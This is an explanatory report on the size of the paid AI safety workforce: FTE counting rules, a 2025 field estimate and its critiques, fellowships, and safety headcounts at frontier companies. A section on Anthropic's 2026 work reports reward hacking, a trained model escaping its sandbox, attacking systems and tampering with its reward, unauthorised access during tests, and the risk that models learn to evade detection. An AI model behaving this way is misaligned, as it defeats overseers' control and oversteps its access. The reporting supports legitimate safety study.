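# The shortage of paid AI safety positions

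## What counts as an AI safety job

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that aims to reduce harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms include misuse, such as criminals using a model to plan an attack, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The field is small, with about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide in 2025 by one count. How many paid positions it offers, and whether that is too few, depends a good deal on what counts as a position.

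*AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places most technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on current models, for instance by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities or studying its internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Theoretical researchers reason, often by proving theorems, about properties that would make future systems safe. In both kinds of research, a lead proposes projects and sets direction, and contributors, many of them software engineers, carry out the work. Non-technical AI safety covers policy, governance and advocacy on the same risks, which includes drafting rules, advising officials and campaigning. Technical and non-technical work also both need people to run payrolls, recruit staff and organise training.

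A dedicated AI safety role is a paid post whose main duty is reducing harm from advanced AI through research, engineering, policy or the support of these. The boundary is unclear for support roles. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for statistics on research and development, counts support staff as research personnel only if they serve research directly. An accountant who works only for one research team qualifies, but one in the firm's general accounts department does not, even if she handles the same project's budget. By that test, the bookkeeper of a small safety nonprofit has an AI safety job, but a payroll clerk who handles the safety team's pay at a large AI company does not. An independent researcher living on a grant is harder to classify because she is paid to do safety work, but her leaving would not create a vacancy for anyone else.

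### Employers and their money

Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, groups research staff into four sectors: business enterprise, government, higher education and private non-profit. AI safety employers fall into the same four.

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, pay their safety staff out of revenue and investors' money. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute pay theirs out of taxes. Universities fund professors, doctoral students and research assistants partly from their own budgets and partly from public or philanthropic research grants. Nonprofits rely mainly on donations. They include METR, which assesses whether new AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and MATS Research, which runs one of the field's larger training programmes. MATS credits Coefficient Giving (formerly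 Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy with keeping that programme going.

Who can create a post depends on who funds it. A philanthropic foundation can add a researcher to a nonprofit with a single grant, but it cannot add one at Anthropic or a government ministry, where managers with their own budgets make that decision. Pay also differs between types of employer. 80,000 Hours gives $222,000 as the median for a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020 and thinks AI safety researchers there may earn more, including at nonprofits. It guesses that universities pay less than either companies or nonprofits.

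Academic jobs in AI safety are also hard to count. Many academics study how to interpret neural networks, or how attackers plant hidden triggers in them, without describing the work as "safety", so a search for that word will miss it. 80,000 Hours regards such research as potentially very relevant to preventing a catastrophe.

### One engineer, three answers

An engineer at an AI company might spend a third of her time on model safeguards and the rest on speed and reliability. Safeguards are the filters and training adjustments that stop a model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Different reasonable rules would count her as 0, 0.33 or 1 safety workers.

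If one counts only people whose main job is safety, she is a zero. If one counts everybody who does an appreciable amount of safety work, she is a one. The figure in between is her full-time equivalent, or FTE, the unit in which most estimates of the field's size appear. One FTE is the work of one full-time person, so two half-time people make one. The OECD defines it for research staff as a ratio, which carries over directly:

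FTE = hours actually spent on the work ÷ hours a full-time person conventionally works in the same period

An employee who spends 600 hours of an 1,800-hour working year on safeguards counts as 600 ÷ 1,800, or 0.33, of a full-time equivalent. By convention, nobody counts as more than 1 in a year, even with overtime. Now suppose she has 59 colleagues who divide their time the same way.

| Rule | One engineer | Team of 60 |
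|---|---|---|
| Count people whose main job is safety | 0 | 0 |
| Add up the share of time spent on safety | 0.33 | 20 |
| Count everyone who does some safety work | 1 | 60 |

Sixty people would be more than 5 per cent of the field on the 2025 figure, and a large company has many teams. The OECD warns that counting only people whose primary function is research underestimates the research effort, while counting everyone who spends any time on research overestimates it. It recommends publishing headcount and FTE side by side, and leaving out of both figures anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year, about 20 working days, on research.

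Real teams divide the work less evenly, which shows an oddity in the first rule. Suppose instead that 10 of the 60 engineers work on safeguards full-time, 20 spend two-fifths of their time on safeguards and 30 spend a tenth. The total is 10 + 8 + 3, or 21 FTE, almost the same as before, but the number of dedicated roles has gone from 0 to 10. Two companies could put nearly equal effort into safety and still look very different in a list of safety jobs, because one concentrates the work in specialist posts and the other spreads it across many engineers.

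MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and found that frontier companies separate safety research from implementation. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementers build them into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not also make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The engineer in the example is an implementer, the group that a count based on job titles is most likely to miss.

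### Four numbers that pass for one

A claim that AI safety has "too few jobs" or "too few people" may rest on any of four quantities:

- Posts that exist: the positions people hold on a given date.
- Vacancies advertised: the openings that employers have made public on that date.
- Posts that funders would pay for: the positions for which money is available if a suitable person turns up.
- People the problem needs: the number who would have to work on AI risk to bring it down to a tolerable level. This depends on how large one thinks the risk is and how hard to reduce, and no employer's budget enters into it.

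A shortage of money and a shortage of suitable candidates can occur separately. *Constraints on effective altruism* illustrates this with two organisations of ten staff each. The page was written for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and which supplied AI safety with many of its early funders and much of its vocabulary. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has been hiring for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, so it could not afford to hire several able people who wrote asking for work.

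Suppose two organizations, A and B, each have ten existing posts. A also has advertised vacancies and money for more posts. B has neither but, unlike A, has found people it would like to hire. Someone browsing a job board would therefore see demand only at A. If a donor gave B another million, the number of filled posts would probably rise within months, while the same million might change nothing at A.

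Adverts are a poor guide in other ways too. MATS Research heard that frontier companies fill implementation posts largely from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems, so outsiders may never hear of a new safety post. Some of the larger organisations in its interviews could clearly have put more people to work, but internal rules fixed their staff numbers, so they had no posts to advertise.

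### The usual way in

Most newcomers to technical work start with an introductory course. 80,000 Hours suggests several, including the AI Alignment Course, which introduces the research, and ARENA, which teaches the engineering. Newcomers often then do a fellowship, and may get a job afterward. A fellowship is a temporary, usually paid training placement in which they work under a mentor for weeks or months.

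Some people get AI safety jobs without a fellowship. A strong software engineer can apply directly for some posts, and Google DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test, that it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Would-be research leads more often take a doctorate, which lasts four to six years. For everyone else, a fellowship matters because it can provide experience working with a hiring manager, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement the manager trusts. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research gave these the most weight, but some found three months too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

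A fellowship can closely resemble a job, but it is temporary and may not lead to a permanent one. Anthropic's lasts four months, in Berkeley, London or remotely, and pays $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. Anthropic states in its advertisement that it does "not guarantee that we will make any full-time offers to fellows", and adds that over 40 per cent of earlier fellows received one. Built In gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent for previous cohorts. Some of the fellows who did not receive an offer went on to safety work elsewhere.

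Not every fellowship place is in AI safety. *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for the January 2027 intake posted by the University of Southern California's engineering careers office, lists tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) alongside tracks in safety and security. Skills in the first two can be used to make models faster or more capable as readily as to make them safer.

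Fellowships also distort totals. Someone who works full-time for four months contributes 0.33 FTE to that year, the same as an engineer who spends a third of her time on safeguards all year. Three consecutive four-month fellowships add up to one full-time worker, but it can happen that none of the three fellows has a job by the following January. Partly for this reason, the OECD prefers to count people on a single date. Counting everyone who worked at some point in the year also risks counting some people twice.

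### Short of people, short of room

People in AI safety often describe the field as talent-constrained, meaning that a lack of suitable people, rather than a lack of money, limits its output. Organisation A fits this description, unlike Organisation B. But 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had done much to spread the idea, defined it differently in 2018 in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, which lists nine ways readers had misunderstood it. Under that definition, an organisation is talent-constrained when a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by "earning to give", that is, working elsewhere for a high salary and donating part of it.

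The two definitions can conflict. Suppose a research group's managers have time for only one more researcher this year. The group would rather have her labour than the $100,000 she could donate from a job in finance, so it passes the 80,000 Hours test. But managers' time limits its output, so it would still hire only one person if a hundred excellent candidates applied. 80,000 Hours made much the same point, noting that several organisations in its survey that year reported that neither money nor skills were holding them back, and that management could be the limit instead.

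It added that a typical hiring round accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants. An employer three times as keen as usual would accept 3 to 30 per cent and would still reject most applicants. Employers usually lack people with a particular and rare combination of skills, which is why the shortage persists. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, a companion piece, warns that an organisation that calls itself talent-constrained is not necessarily about to hire many people, and that difficulty hiring can hold it back even while it keeps its bar high.

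The imaginary research group is limited by its absorptive capacity, which is the number of new people an organisation can supervise and put to good use in a given time. If five senior researchers can each supervise two beginners, the organisation can absorb ten, however much money it has. *High absorbency career paths* applies the idea to whole careers. It lists AI safety researcher as a low-absorbency career, where a hundred recruits are worth much less if only a handful can find a place.

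Employers in AI safety say they can't find enough people, while applicants say there are too few jobs. Managers interviewed by MATS Research reported a scarcity of experienced researchers and said their needs went unfilled because they had no one to supervise beginners. MATS Research acknowledges that these interviews gave impressions rather than measurements. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study, the field had by then been saying for at least a year that it needed more people, including people from other professions, and many of them came. Thirteen interviewees, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations, called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made, though a sample of people still trying to get in will tend to miss those who got in easily. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*,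 which discusses effective altruism jobs in general, offers the opinion that supply had "far, far outrun demand" and invites correction from anyone with data on particular subfields. It also describes a woman who had spent eight years at a leading organisation in the movement and was now competing with newcomers for her next job.

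## The 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers

The figure of about 1,100 comes from two lists of organisations that Stephen McAleese compiled in September 2025 for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. He estimated that 67 active technical organisations had 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and 49 non-technical ones had 500. He counted people already at work, not vacancies, and his number for each organisation is an informed guess.

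### From a list of names to a total

McAleese found employers through web searches, Gemini Deep Research (a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results) and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. For each organisation, he recorded its kind of work, the year it opened and, if it had closed, the year it closed. He then estimated its number of FTEs after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profile and publications, including the names on them. He calls this estimate "an intuitive guess". At non-technical organisations, where often only some of the staff work on AI safety, he also had to guess the fraction who did.

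The technical list adds up to 629 FTEs, or 604 after subtracting the 25 FTEs at three groups that had closed by 2024. The non-technical list didn't need this correction.

The guessing is visible in the numbers. Of the 66 active entries in the technical table, 30 are multiples of five, and those 30 hold almost two-thirds of the FTEs. (The text gives 67 active organisations, but the table has one row fewer. The non-technical table also falls slightly short of the text, with 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The calculations below use the tables.)

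Six organisations account for over a third of the technical total: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, with 29. Another 38 organisations have five or fewer technical FTEs each and contribute 128 in total. If McAleese's figure for any one of those 38 were off by half, the total would barely change, but the same error for Anthropic would change it by 20.

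### How fast the field grew

In 2022 McAleese had made a similar estimate of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40 per cent a year:

(1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) = 1.40

On these figures, the technical field grew by 26 per cent a year and the non-technical field by 71 per cent. Some of that growth is only apparent, because the 2025 lists include organisations that already existed in 2022 but that he had not counted then. The tables give each organisation's founding year, so readers can work out roughly how much.

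| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count made in 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Organisations open in 2022, at their 2025 size | 386 | 294 | 680 |
| Organisations that opened in 2023–2025 | +243 | +195 | +438 |
| Organisations that closed | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Count made in 2025 | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

The gap of 280 between the first two rows reflects both hiring by organisations McAleese already knew about and the addition of organisations he had missed. The missed organisations clearly account for a substantial part of the gap, since he listed about 20 technical organisations in 2022 and the 2025 table includes 39 that were already open in 2022. He also seems to have counted non-technical work more broadly the second time. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge, went from four or five FTEs in the first count to 25 in the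 second.

One change, however, lowers the 2025 count relative to the 2022 count. The 2022 count included about 80 technical people outside the listed organisations, including independent researchers, academics and participants in training programmes. The 2025 tables have no row for this group and list only a couple of individuals by name.

The field grew by more than 17 per cent a year. That would have been the rate, from 680 workers to 1,093, if the organisations open in 2022 had hired nobody since, but they did hire. The 40 per cent figure is probably too high, because the first count probably missed a larger share of the field than the second. An annual rate between the two fits the evidence, and the lists cannot narrow it much further.

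McAleese fitted exponential curves to the years 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21 per cent a year for technical FTEs and 24 per cent for technical organisations. The 21 per cent should be treated with caution because he had no staff numbers for earlier years, so he gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it opened. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. Adding up the table in this way gives 56 technical FTEs for 2015, but a commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

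This method assumes organisations never grow, so the fitted rate reflects new organisations but not hiring at existing ones. His 2022 model instead had each organisation grow in a straight line from its founding to its current size, which gave a rate of 28 per cent. He thinks this may be more realistic, though it doesn't fit organisations that expand quickly and then level off.

Another commenter noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and inferred that capabilities work (making AI systems more able) was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, faster than safety's 21 per cent. The same problem undermines this comparison, because his evidence is largely hiring inside existing companies, which the 21 per cent leaves out.

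McAleese reports growth of about 30 per cent a year for non-technical FTEs, but the figure comes from a linear model, which adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage rate falls as the field grows. For example, a line from zero in 2010 to 500 in 2025 adds 33 people a year, which is a very high rate at the start and only 7 per cent by the end. The 30 per cent must therefore be some kind of average, and it is a poor basis for a forecast. McAleese also saw growth speed up around 2023, which a straight line would not capture.

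His one piece of evidence from outside the lists comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. In 2022 he found 45 researchers there who had tagged their profiles "AI governance", and by 2025 there were over 300. Anyone can add a tag, so some of the increase may reflect the popularity of the term, but it is consistent with the rapid growth in non-technical work shown in the tables.

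Another commenter thought the technical curves seemed to be flattening in 2025. McAleese pointed out that the year was not over and that he had yet to include organisations that would open in its last months. New groups also take time to put up a website, so the latest year in a count like this tends to look low.

### What the commenters found

The simplest error was a duplicate entry for Apart Research, which runs research hackathons. The original table listed it with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. McAleese replaced both rows with a single entry of 30, and the technical total in his text went from 620 to 604.

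A few commenters checked entries they knew something about. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. Another commenter believed Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40, where he had 30. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on the risks in question, since the centre also covers ethics and the humanities, and expected the same of other broad institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. These corrections are +8, +10 and −19, so they nearly cancel out. Three checks by people who chose to comment are a weak sample, but they suggest that the tables undercount technical groups and overcount broad policy institutes.

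The low counts for frontier companies caused the most surprise. When asked why Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people, McAleese said he had looked at their research agendas and publications and counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He accepted that many staff might work on safety some of the time. Engineers who split their time therefore count as zero in his tables, even though he reports his results in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

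A later count suggests that the gap at the companies is large. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety workers, according to a summary of her column in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese has 85 technical FTEs at the first three and does not list xAI, where the summary puts the safety team at two or three people. Replacing his number with hers would raise the total for the field from 1,100 to about 1,400. However, her figure is second-hand, and Mentat complains that it is unclear what she counted as safety. Her estimate also came six months after his, so some of the difference may be due to hiring.

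One commenter estimated that the 2025 technical figure was too low by 50 to 100 per cent, based on how much McAleese had revised his figures for past years. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, but by 2025 he put it at more than 100. The commenter suggested that each time McAleese updates the list, he finds people who have been in the field for years. If that is still happening, the 2025 list is also missing people he will find later.

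McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that changing the model had also raised the figures for the early years. The model change matters a great deal for 2016, since Google DeepMind alone contributes 30 people to that year's total. 2022 is a fairer test because he was counting the current year and didn't need a model to estimate it. He found roughly 220 technical FTEs that year, excluding the 80 people outside organisations. The organisations already open in 2022 have 386 in the later table, or 75 per cent more. Some of that increase is hiring since 2022, so the share he had missed must be smaller. The commenter's lower figure of 50 per cent seems possible, but 100 per cent looks too high unless the 2025 list has worse gaps than the 2022 one.

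The count may have some serious gaps. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many more people work on AI safety, including academics who do not use the label. Chinese institutes were also absent, including some that do use the label. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a stand-in for the field, and said he might add an "other" category. Someone else estimated that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing.

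### Why other estimates differ

Estimates of the size of the technical field already differed by a factor of three in 2022. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put it at about 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. His 2022 figure came from some ten groups with about ten researchers each. McAleese got 300 because he listed twice as many organisations and added the 80 people outside them. Todd's numbers imply growth of 27 per cent a year, close to the rates above despite his lower total.

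*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, from December 2022, gives about 400 full-time equivalents working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The figure excludes people still training for such work. It replaced an earlier estimate of 300, and 80,000 Hours stressed that the increase reflected a better estimate, not a hundred new researchers. The organisation combined three methods, shown here with the average and 90 per cent confidence range.

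| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lists in AI Watch, a public database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| An earlier method by Gavin Leech, which estimates the relevant share of academic work | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list, with some groups reclassified | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

The geometric means, which reduce the effect of one very high estimate, are about 310 and 107. The total has a range of 200 to 1,000. The method that tries to include academics wherever they work gives by far the highest technical figure and the widest range. 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 2,357. Including them would have put the field above 1,000 in 2022, three years before McAleese's list reached that level.

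In early 2024 a forum user called Vaipan asked how the figure of 400 had changed now that so many new organisations had appeared. McAleese applied his 28 per cent growth rate to it, which gives about 580 for that spring. He added that the real number could be much higher because he suspected universities had grown faster than the new nonprofits. The same rate gives about 840 for September 2025. His new count of about 1,100 was about 30 per cent higher.

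80,000 Hours now gives a higher number than McAleese. Its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) says that 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match humans at most economically valuable mental work. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, also from 80,000 Hours, gives the same number for people working on major AI risks and adds that not all of them focus on AI systems that might seek power for themselves. The organisation's 2022 estimate of 400 covered only existential catastrophe, so the difference between the two estimates does not measure growth.

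Neither article breaks the figure down. Even a total of 2,000 would require about 900 people whom McAleese did not count. Olson's estimate accounts for perhaps 290 of them. The rest would have to come from universities, Chinese institutes, government departments and companies without a safety label. The commenters' reports make that believable, but nobody has published a list of these people.

### The range

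A reasonable range for dedicated AI safety roles in late 2025 is 1,000 to 2,000 FTEs. The low end is McAleese's total, counting only those staff at the broad policy institutes who work on these risks. Raising his technical figure by the commenter's full 100 per cent brings the total to about 1,700, and adding the missing policy staff and Chinese groups could bring it close to 2,000. The true figure is more likely to be above 1,100 than below it, because most of the errors found so far are omissions. The 80,000 Hours figure of a few thousand is a judgement, but it is more suitable for a count that also includes academics and engineers whose work reduces AI risk but isn't labelled AI safety.

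The yearly increase matters more than the total to someone looking for a job. The tables imply that the field gained between 140 and 230 FTEs a year from 2022 to 2025, after subtracting jobs lost to closures. The lower figure is right if existing organisations did not grow, and the higher one if the original count of 400 was accurate. Even if McAleese missed half the field throughout, the increase would be 280 to 460 a year. People who quit would also have left openings.

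## Safety staff at the frontier AI companies

About 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee. He gave the figure in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future. The figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI come from outsiders and are less reliable.

### Company by company

The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups that Kolter described. The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, and the preparedness team works on OpenAI's framework for dangerous abilities. The alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values. The model policy team develops the Model Spec, a document on how the models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. Kolter had a reason to count generously, because OpenAI's commitment to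 safety was at issue in the trial. Some people in these groups may not meet the definition of a dedicated AI safety role.

OpenAI has roughly 4,500 employees, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart that the news site The Information updated in July 2026. Safety staff therefore make up 4.4 per cent of its workforce, but that share may soon fall. In March, Tetley (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on the company's hiring plans in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. If OpenAI grew from 4,500 employees to 9,000, it would need another 200 safety staff to keep the same share.

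Olson's Bloomberg column gives a total of 373 safety staff at four companies, including 119 at Anthropic. The companies had declined to supply numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, such as aligning models with human values, keeping them secure or preventing them from driving users into psychosis. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, describes this method, which partly answers Mentat's complaint that Olson left "safety" undefined.

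Its count includes fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), though neither group holds a dedicated safety role. It also relies on judgements about whether to include people with the title "member of technical staff", which reveals almost nothing about what a person does. Olson accepts that the count probably missed relevant people.

Anthropic told her that 119 was well below the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". That is close to the definition of a dedicated role, so Anthropic was claiming that Glass.ai had missed full-time safety staff, not just engineers who help out occasionally. The objection is plausible given how Glass.ai worked. But Anthropic declined to give its own figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the right number is 150 or 500.

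Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), which makes the 119 safety staff 6 per cent of the total. The total is now much higher. In October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a share sale. Citing the prospectus, Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last 12 months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5,000 employees, or slightly more if revenue from the last quarter of 2025 is included. Either Anthropic more than doubled its staff in eight months or the February figure was already out of date. With 5,000 employees, it would need 300 safety staff to reach 6 per cent.

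In July, the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reported that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to stop people using its models for nuclear weapons development, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud. Filling all 32 posts would add more than a quarter to Glass.ai's count, though it is doubtful that fraud prevention fits the definition used here.

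Google DeepMind told Olson that it had an extensive team contributing to safety across the company, but gave no number. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from the total of 373 leaves 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If 200 were at OpenAI, as Kolter's testimony suggests, Google DeepMind had roughly 50. This roughly agrees with the commenter who corrected McAleese's list in 2025 and put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. However, OpenAI complained that Glass.ai's estimate was too low. If Glass.ai found fewer than 200 people there, more of the 254 must have been at Google DeepMind. Olson gives Google DeepMind's workforce as about 4,000.

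The evidence on xAI is poor. Mentat's figure of two or three safety staff comes from an unnamed report, and xAI did not answer Olson's emails. Her column does not cover Meta, and this report has no established figure for Meta's safety staff.

| Company | Safety staff | Date and origin | All staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | May 2026, Kolter's testimony | about 4,500 | 4.4% |
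| Anthropic | 119, disputed by the company | March 2026, Glass.ai for Olson | about 2,000 | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 40 to 50 | 2025 forum comment; subtraction from Glass.ai's total | about 4,000 | about 1% |
| Meta | not established | – | – | – |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 2026, unnamed report repeated by Mentat | not established | – |

Job adverts add only a little information about safety staff. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the openings on the companies' websites in early March by type of work. Research made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. The analysis has no separate category for safety. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, with about 50 in research and 200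 in sales and related work. Safety research can have accounted for only some of those 50. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advert may lead to ten hires or to none.

### Research posts and implementation posts

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's account of its work in 2026, contains good examples of both safety research and implementation. The company published it on 31 August that year, a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

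In reinforcement learning, models practise tasks in software environments that score their attempts. Some environments have flaws that let a model earn a high score without doing the task, a behaviour known as reward hacking. To learn how such flaws affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Other companies can use the findings of safety research like this.

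The implementation work was repairing the environments that Anthropic uses to train its real models. In April the company froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent for reward hacking, broken tasks and other faults, and returned those to use only after engineers had fixed them. The engineers had to know how each environment worked and what skill it was meant to teach, and make sure the model could still learn that skill after the repair.

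Sometimes an idea needs changing before it can go into production. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a human. Anthropic had to modify the classifier before using it in training, because a model that lost rewards whenever it was caught might learn to avoid being caught.

The interviews by MATS Research give two further reasons why companies fill implementation posts mostly with their own engineers. People cannot study this work outside a frontier company because nobody else has the production systems. The work also requires senior software engineering skills, which usually come from years in industry. A fellow may publish a good paper after three months on a research project without ever having changed a large codebase that hundreds of people depend on.

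AI tools may be adding to the preference for experienced engineers. Managers told MATS Research that senior engineers notice and fix badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

The companies also hire outsiders. In a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company's Safeguards team invited applications at several levels of seniority from people with a strong machine learning background, with "No specific safety experience needed". The 23 interviews by MATS Research also covered nonprofits, funders and government bodies, so the finding about frontier companies must rest on a handful of conversations. These are good evidence that internal transfer is common, but they give only a weak indication of its frequency.

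Internal transfer also moves the vacancy. When a product engineer takes a safety post, the company's next advert is for a product engineer.

### Posts that appear and disappear

In 2023 OpenAI announced its best-known safety team, Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on safety research. Less than a year later, by mid-2024, it had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety staff had left.

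Later in 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified in the Musk trial that she left at the end of the year, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, Courthouse News reported. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, according to another newsletter, Memorandum.

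The number of posts lost to these closures is uncertain. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of the research that the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams used to do. A researcher who moves from a closed safety team to the alignment team still has a dedicated safety role, but one who moves to a product team probably does not. The departures in 2024 suggest that some posts were lost. Without an earlier figure counted the same way, Kolter's figure of 200 does not show whether the total has grown or shrunk since then.

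Closing a team eliminates its posts, including any vacancies, whereas a resignation by itself leaves a post open to be filled. When Mrinank Sharma quit as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026, his post became vacant but the team still existed.

New safety posts can appear quickly, but filling one does not always add a person to the field. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). About five weeks later Bloomberg ran the headline *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). If that person already worked on safety at Anthropic, the field would grow only when Anthropic, or whichever employer was last in the chain of replacements, hired someone new to the field.

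### The 150 engineers at Anthropic

The largest movement of staff at any of these companies in 2026 may have created no safety posts. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, would attract well-resourced attackers, and that its methods for controlling access had not kept up with its own use of AI agents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

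Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Some coverage still described the secondment as though it were just beginning. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, published after the August account, reported that the company "is seconding" 150 product engineers.

Under the definition used here, the 150 engineers did not hold dedicated safety roles. If one of them had resigned in May, Anthropic would have needed a new product engineer. Reliability work also mostly involves keeping a service running, which has little to do with harm from advanced AI. Anthropic does not say how the engineers divided their time among the three areas.

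They did contribute labour, however. If all 150 worked full-time on the effort for three months, they contributed:

150 × 3/12 = 37.5 FTE

That would be nearly a third of Glass.ai's figure of 119. If they spent only a third of their time on security, and only that time is counted, the figure falls to 12.5. A count based on people's current duties on 1 May could have included all 150 and more than doubled the total for Anthropic's safety staff. By September, most of them would have dropped out of the count without anybody losing a job.

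The effort may still have reduced risk more than a few new posts would have. Among other results, fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems holding customer data or model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and computing clusters began to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic probably could not have hired and trained 150 outsiders in time to do the same work that spring. For people looking for safety jobs, though, the effort shows that a company can respond to an urgent safety problem on a large scale without advertising any posts.

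### A separate team or part of every engineer's job

Anthropic told Olson that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function". Olson thinks the real measure of a company's commitment is where it puts its money, and a few hundred safety staff among 11,000 employees seemed very few. Anthropic says that figure is an undercount, so the two disagree about the number of safety staff as well as how a company should organise safety work.

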